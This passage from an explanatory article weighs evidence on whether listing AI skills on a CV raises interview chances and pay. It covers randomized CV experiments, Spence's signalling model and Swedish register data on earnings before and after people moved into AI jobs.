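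The results of the two experiments are closer than their headline findings suggest. A candidate who wins 58% of paired comparisons has 1.4 times the odds of one who wins half. If the same ratio applied to real applications, it would raise an interview rate of 7.3% to about 9.8%. Firpo and colleagues could reliably detect only an increase of 4.2 points or more, so they would probably have missed an effect of this size. The effect may also have grown between 2021 and 2025, as employers became far more familiar with AI skills.

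Firpo and colleagues then showed the same CVs to 771 people with hiring experience, also on Prolific. The participants guessed that about 31 of 50 employers had invited the candidate with AI skills and about 29 had invited the one without. The true figure was about 4 in 50 for each. Survey participants may be right about which candidate employers prefer, but their answers are a poor guide to how often employers invite either one.

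The effect also depended on how often recruiters used AI themselves. In the experiment by Stephany and colleagues, recruiters who used AI at least weekly gave AI-skilled engineers nearly a 75% chance, while those who used it monthly or less were close to indifferent, giving AI-skilled candidates a 50% to 55% chance in all three jobs. People who take online surveys for money may well use AI more than the average hiring manager. If so, the experiment's overall estimate is too high.

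### A skill or a sign of ability

Because the AI skill is randomly assigned to invented candidates, hidden talent can't explain recruiters' responses the way it might explain Krueger's results. Recruiters can respond only to what is on the page, but they may still take the skill as evidence of talent. Firpo and colleagues' survey participants did, rating the candidate with AI skills higher on cognitive skills in general (4.01 out of 5, against 3.84) and slightly lower on social skills.

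Economists call this signalling, after a model that Michael Spence published in 1973. For example, able workers might produce 60,000 in a one-year job and others 50,000, and the employer can't tell them apart. An able worker would want at least 5,000 in return for the effort of getting a certificate, and a less able one 12,000. If people with the certificate earn 10,000 more, only the able workers will get it. Certificate holders then produce 10,000 more than the others, so employers have good reason to keep paying them that much more, even if the course taught nothing.

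Whether the pay comes from the skill or the signal matters a great deal for a government that wants to train everyone, though not for one person deciding whether to take the course. Krueger suggested that public training programmes concentrate on computer skills. That makes sense only if the skills themselves are worth something, because a certificate that everyone holds no longer identifies anyone as able.

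Recruiters gave self-reported AI skills nearly as much credit as certificates, even though a signal is supposed to work because it is hard to fake. Perhaps they valued the skill itself and believed what applicants wrote. They may not keep giving self-reported skills that much credit, because anyone can add "prompt engineering" to a CV in seconds, and recruiters will learn less from it as more applicants do so.

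Neither experiment measured pay. An employer may prefer the candidate with AI skills and offer the same salary, and Payscale's finding that most employers pay nothing extra for these skills suggests that many do. More interviews should eventually lead to better offers for some candidates, but a 60% chance of winning a comparison can't be converted into a pay premium. Unlike the wage studies, the experiments show that a listed AI skill can influence employers by itself. Koll and colleagues tried to show the same for pay with their patent method, but it relied on an assumption that is much harder to defend.

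### Swedish workers before and after an AI job

The closest thing to a before-and-after study of pay comes from Sweden. Hellsten (2025), in *Essays on Automation and Work*, matched job advertisements from 2014 to 2020 with the people hired, using the employer, occupation, place and date, and used official registers to find their actual earnings in the new job and the one before. About 2,000 of the hires were for jobs that probably required AI skills.

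These workers earned 22% more than other new hires of similar age, education and experience. The premium was 5% within the same occupation, and it disappeared within the same firm. People who developed AI were an exception, with a premium of 8% that remained within the same firm. Hellsten also found that firms hiring AI workers paid all their staff about 11% more than comparable firms.

Hellsten then compared each person's earnings in the last full year of the old job with those in the first full year of the new one. Changing jobs usually brings a raise, so the comparison group was other people who changed jobs. Those who moved into AI jobs did not get larger raises than the others. They already earned more before they moved, and Hellsten concludes that firms were not using higher pay to compete for them.

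This fits the view that AI jobs go to people who would be well paid anyway. It also fits a simpler explanation, that many of them already had the skill and earned more for it in their previous job. The registers show when someone started an AI job, but not when they learned to do it. Hellsten also had to exclude recent graduates and people who had been out of work from this comparison, and some of them may have only just acquired their AI skills.

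The estimate is also imprecise. Among people from the same previous occupation, the extra raise is 0.016 log points, with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. An extra raise of 5%, as large as the whole premium within occupations, would fit the data about as well as no extra raise. When Hellsten compared people with the same previous earnings, however, those who entered AI jobs got significantly larger raises.

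The Danish study of chatbot users by Humlum and Vestergaard is more precise, but it provides little evidence about someone who spends two years learning to build models. The best test of that kind of training would be an oversubscribed course that admits applicants by lottery, because the winners and losers would be equally able and keen. Comparing their tax records a few years later would show how much the training raised their earnings.
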